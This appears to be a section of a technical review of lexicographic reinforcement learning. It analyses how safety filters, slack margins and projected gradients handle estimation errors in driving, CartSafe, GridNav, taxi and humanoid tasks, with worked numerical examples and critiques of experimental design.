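With 1,000 test episodes, chance in testing cannot explain the differences in collisions, but chance in training might, because the paper does not state how many times each agent was trained. The two ranked agents used the same kind of filter, but the one with the redesigned network had a third as many collisions and needed about 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the other. This is the study's best evidence that better value estimates make a filter work better, though the redesign could also have improved the car's driving in other ways.

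The results include no travel times, so they don't show whether the safety filter was too strict. A low collision rate alone can be misleading. At one point in training, the car with the weighted reward had fewer collisions because it stopped abruptly in the middle of the road and waited for all the traffic to clear.

Before the test, Li and Czarnecki adjusted the width of the safety band by hand on the training roads. This is a reasonable fix for a filter that is visibly too loose or too tight, but it creates a mismatch, because the car's traffic-rule estimates were based on later choices among the actions the old band allowed.

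### Underestimated danger

For each action, the network with the fewest collisions estimates a separate safety value for each of up to 32 nearby cars and uses the lowest, which is the value for the most threatening car. This can still understate the danger, because a collision with any of the cars counts, so the true danger is at least as great as the danger from the worst single car.

Suppose that accelerating has an independent 10 percent risk of hitting each of three crossing cars, and braking has a 5 percent risk from one car behind. The true values are about −0.27 for accelerating and −0.05 for braking, a gap of 0.22, so a band of 0.2 should exclude accelerating. If the network takes the lowest single-car value for each action, it gets −0.10 and −0.05, a gap of 0.05, and accelerating passes. Every single-car estimate is exact, so the filter wrongly admits accelerating only because of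 how the network combines them.

Noise has the opposite effect, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If all 32 cars were equally dangerous and the errors were independent, the lowest estimate would be about two standard deviations too low, by symmetry with Rawat's simulation of the largest of 32 estimates. The estimates share most of their network weights, so their errors are probably not independent and the effect is smaller. Judging by the collision rate, the gain from learning about one car at a time outweighed both problems.

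The studies of constrained agents described in an earlier section found that noise and bootstrapping also cause agents to underestimate costs. To counter this, *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a cautious cost estimate that accounts for its own uncertainty. This improves compliance with the cost limit but can reduce the reward.

A ranked filter would involve the same trade-off. Suppose the car has rarely merged into heavy traffic. An ensemble's value estimates average −0.04 for merging, with a spread of 0.07, and −0.02 for staying in lane, with a spread of 0.005. If the filter subtracts three times the spread, the values become −0.25 and −0.035. The gap is now more than 0.2, so the filter excludes merging, although the averages differ by only 0.02. The car then turns from the wrong lane or runs out of time, so the extra caution would show up in the results as broken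 traffic rules.

An ensemble would not reveal the mistake in the example with three crossing cars, because every member that takes the lowest value across cars makes the same mistake.

### A lexicographic Q-network on three tasks

Skalse and colleagues built LDQN, a neural-network version of their tolerance-band algorithm. It minimizes cost first and then maximizes reward. They compared it with two of their own policy-gradient methods, LA2C and LPPO, which rank cost and reward in the same order, and with three existing methods for constrained tasks: RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC. They ran each method ten times on each task.

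In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole, earning more reward the higher the pole is and incurring a cost when it leaves a safe region. LDQN earned the most reward of the methods that learned fairly safe behaviour, about as much as agents that ignored cost. But it sometimes left the safe region, although the task allows a high reward without leaving it. The intended slack probably doesn't explain this, since it was only 0.1 percent of the best estimate, or 0.01 for an expected cost of 10, the limit set for RCPO. Errors in the cost estimates or incomplete training could have led LDQN to admit the wrong actions.

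GridNav is a large grid with a goal and unsafe squares. At each step, the agent has a 10 percent chance of moving in a random direction. LDQN had the lowest cost of any method but earned no reward. Plots of its behaviour show that it mostly stayed near the starting square. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward at a somewhat higher cost.

An over-narrow filter would produce this result, and the way the researchers set the slack makes one likely. The slack in GridNav was 5 percent of the best cost estimate, so it almost disappears in places where the best action has almost no cost. (The printed setting leaves out the absolute value that the paper's general formula includes. With negative values it would admit no action at all, so the experiments presumably used the general formula.)

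An agent three squares away from an unsafe square needs about three unlucky moves in a row to end up there by chance. If one of the four random directions is bad and each unlucky move has a probability of 0.025, the risk is 0.025³, or about 0.00002. Two squares away, it is about 0.0006. Stepping closer therefore adds a negligible risk but multiplies the existing risk by 40, so a slack of 5 percent excludes the step. Even with perfect estimates, the filter would keep the agent as far as possible from every unsafe square. With a network's errors, which are surely larger than 0.000001, the choice among the safe squares would be close to random.

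Other explanations are possible. If every route to the goal passes close to unsafe squares, a strict ranking of cost above reward requires the agent to stay away, and LDQN's policy was correct. The agent may also have seldom reached the goal during training, since it took random actions only 5 percent of the time. Its reward estimates would then not have favored going there, whatever the filter allowed. The paper does not investigate the cause. A good first check would be to compare the learned costs with exact ones at the starting square.

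The comparison with the constrained methods also gives LDQN an advantage on safety, because RCPO only had to keep the cost in GridNav below 5, while LDQN kept minimizing it. LA2C and LPPO are fairer comparisons because they ranked the objectives in the same order as LDQN.

In the third task, Intersection, a car must get through dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every method had about as many collisions as a driver that acted at random, but still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second objective when the first is too difficult. That description is generous for a safety filter, because if the penalty estimates don't separate safe actions from unsafe ones, choosing the highest-reward action among those that pass the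 filter offers no protection.

The supplement also varies a fixed slack in CartSafe from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and reports that performance changes fairly gradually, which is reassuring about the choice of slack in that task. This result gives little evidence about GridNav, where the costs that matter may be thousands of times smaller than 0.2.

### Planning around a forbidden action

An agent can lose much less reward to a filter if it takes the filter into account before it reaches the blocked action. Kalweit and colleagues make this point in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), which restricts the maximum in the learning target to a set of safe actions. Prioritized Q-learning makes the same correction for its lower-priority objectives, but uses a higher-priority objective instead of a safety check to restrict the actions.

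Their example is a small task with one unsafe state. Ordinary Q-learning chooses an upper path that goes through this state and returns 3. If a safety check operates only when the agent acts, the agent still starts along the upper path because it estimates a return of 3. The check then stops it from entering the unsafe state, and the only alternative returns 1. With the restricted maximum, the agent learns from the start that the upper path is worth only 1, so it takes a lower path that returns 2.

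The unsafe state is known in this example, so it doesn't test what happens when the check makes mistakes. A simple extension suggests that the restricted maximum would still help. Suppose the check wrongly allows the unsafe state in a share p of updates, and the estimate averages over all updates. The estimated value of the upper path is then 3p + 1 · (1 − p), which stays below 2 as long as p is less than one half. The agent therefore takes the lower path and doesn't have to rely on the faulty check when it acts. An agent that applies the check only when it acts will reach the dangerous choice in every episode and enter the unsafe state whenever the check fails.

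The same averaging can cause harm when the state is safe. If the check wrongly blocks the state in more than half of the updates, the agent abandons a path worth 3.

### Fixed and percentage margins in a taxi task

Alcaraz tested his agents on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi earns a reward of 100 for delivering a passenger and loses a little for each step. The taxi must not drive on the pavement, exceed the speed limit or stop on the road, though some of these rules have exceptions. A separate program judges each action and gives −1 for a violation. The agent filters actions by their estimated value for avoiding violations, then by their estimated reward. One version keeps only the actions with the highest value at the filtering step, while the other also keeps those within a tolerance margin of it.

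Each agent trained for two million steps with a constant learning rate of 0.05, and Alcaraz then watched a separate run of the final policy. In the basic task, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a rule. It lost the other 2 by taking an unnecessary step back, because its state didn't indicate when morning was about to end, not because of a filter error.

On a map with a shortcut across the pavement, the strict taxi avoided the shortcut, while the one with a fixed margin of 1 took it, earning more reward but committing one violation. The designer asked for this trade-off, so the result shows that slack can lead to violations, but not whether a margin helps while the estimates are still converging.

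The slack applies at every decision, so a fixed margin of 1 does not limit the taxi to one violation per trip. It also puts a single immediate violation exactly on the edge of the band. A margin of 1.5 would separate one violation from two, with room on both sides.

The percentage margin that Alcaraz proposes, with ρ as the chosen share, keeps an action if

Q(s, a) ≥ max Q − ρ · (max Q − min Q)

Setting the cutoff below the best action's value by a fraction ρ of the gap between the best and worst values adapts the filter to the scale of the rewards, but also makes it depend on the worst action. With the dry-road safety values and ρ = 20 percent, the cutoff is 0.98 − 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.944, so slowing down and braking pass. If the estimate for accelerating falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the cutoff drops to 0.864 and keeping speed passes too. The vehicle then keeps its speed because of an error in the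 estimate for an action that the filter excludes in either case. Adding a much worse action, such as swerving onto the pavement, would have the same effect even if the estimates were accurate.

The percentage margin also gives no protection when only two actions remain. At any percentage below 100, the lower of two unequal estimates falls outside the margin. If the values are 0.999 and 0.998, as in the thesis's example of estimates that have not fully converged, the filter discards the second action, just as the strict rule would. It keeps both only if a much worse third action widens the range.

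In a version of the taxi task without the time penalty before pickup, the taxi delayed picking up its passenger until evening, when an exception would let it drive fast. It earned the highest possible reward with no violations. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and treats it as a separate problem. A more accurate filter would not prevent it, because the behavior does not come from estimation errors and complies with the rules as written.

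### Projected gradients in place of a filter

Filtering by Q-estimate requires the agent to check every action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, avoid the filter by ranking changes to the policy instead of actions. For each objective i, the agent estimates a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which to move the policy's weights to improve that objective fastest. It then looks for the direction d that is closest to the lowest objective's gradient and satisfies

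gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every objective i

To a first approximation, such a step makes no objective worse. Suppose the policy has two weights, with a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a travel-time gradient of (−1, 1). Following the travel-time gradient would reduce safety. The closest permitted direction is (0, 1), which still improves travel time and leaves safety unchanged.

When objectives conflict strongly, the method may permit no change at all. At each update, it therefore picks a random number N and works on only the N most important objectives, dropping more if it still finds no useful direction. Qiu and colleagues call this subproblem exploration.

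The method was tested on a simulated agent that must, in order of priority, stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it. The table gives average returns over ten random seeds after a million steps. An obstacle score of 0 means the agent stayed out of the obstacle.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA, from Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
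| LPPO, from Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, and its goal return was about 40 percent lower than that of the two older methods. That trade is right under the ranking, but a strict reading of the ranking would put the full method last, because it scored 98 for staying on the map and the others scored 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover random exploration and count the objective as met. In effect, they allow some slack when they judge the results, although the method itself uses none.

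Qiu and colleagues point out that the older methods also depend on thresholds and other settings that are hard to choose. Better settings might have improved them, so the table partly measures how easy each method is to tune.

Replacing the filter still leaves a need for accurate values, because the gradients depend on advantage estimates. These measure how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Without subproblem exploration, the agent visited too few states early in training, its advantage estimates were biased, and harmful directions appeared to be permitted. With two goals, it ended up favouring the less important one, scoring 604 on it and 199 on the more important one.

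In the two-weight example, suppose the agent estimates the safety gradient as (0.2, 1) when it is really (1, 0). The product with the travel-time gradient is now +0.8, so the method detects no conflict and takes the full step, making the vehicle less safe. This error is equivalent to a wrongful admission, but it changes the policy in many states at once.

Even exact gradients are averages over the states the agent visits. If a step improves safety by 0.02 in 90 percent of those states and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest, the average still rises by 0.008, so the method accepts the step. A filter would at least compare the actions at each crosswalk separately.

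The proof that a step makes no objective worse also has a gap in the case that matters most, when two objectives conflict. It limits the step size to at most 2(gᵢ · d)/(Lᵢ‖d‖²), where Lᵢ measures how quickly the gradient changes. When objectives conflict, the projected direction lies exactly on the boundary, so gᵢ · d and the largest allowed step are both zero. Any nonzero step can then slightly lower the more important objective. The loss shrinks with the square of the step size, but losses from many small steps could add up.

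A second test used a simulated humanoid that should stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. Over five seeds, ordinary training with a weighted reward scored 571 on staying upright and LPPG-RL scored 543, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. LPPG-RL scored higher on moving forward (108 against 62) and used less energy. Qiu and colleagues attribute its lower score on staying upright to their random choice of N, which makes that objective the main target in only about a third of updates.

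### Comparisons that change several things at once

The driving study has the largest improvement, but the cause is the least clear. The ranked car differed from the one with a weighted reward in at least five ways: it filtered actions, learned each objective with a separate network, explored for one objective at a time, used hand-written rules for lane changes and comfort, and had a hand-tuned band. Any of these could account for much of the drop in collisions from 32.9 to 10.9 percent. For example, because of the hand-written rules, the ranked car never had to learn which lane changes were invalid.

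Testing every combination of five such changes would take 32 versions of the car, or 9,600 hours of computation with ten runs each and 30 hours per run, as in the original training. Removing one feature at a time from the finished design needs only five extra versions, but it can miss dependencies between features. A wide band may help a car with noisy estimates and harm one with accurate estimates, so a test with only one network would show only one of these effects.

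The table shows what differed in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Runs | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Czarnecki, weighted reward and ranking | Not stated | At least the five features above |
| Li and Czarnecki, two ranked cars | Not stated | Network design and training time |
| Skalse and colleagues, LDQN and RCPO | 10 per task | Learning method, exploration and the goal itself |
| Alcaraz, strict rule and fixed margin | One test run of the final policy | The margin |
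| Qiu and colleagues, with and without subproblem exploration | 10 | The choice of objectives at each update |

Only the last two comparisons vary a single factor, and neither measures how noise affects a filter. In the taxi task, the margin allowed a real violation, and LPPG-RL has no filter.

Final scores can also hide errors that cancel out. Wrongly excluding actions tends to make a car slower and safer, while wrongly admitting them tends to make it faster and more dangerous, so a filter that makes many errors of both kinds could have the same collision rate as an accurate one. A collision rate of 3.6 percent might come from a filter that is nearly always right, in traffic where some collisions are unavoidable, or from one that often admits dangerous actions, if the comfort rule, which avoids extreme manoeuvres, usually stops the car from taking them.
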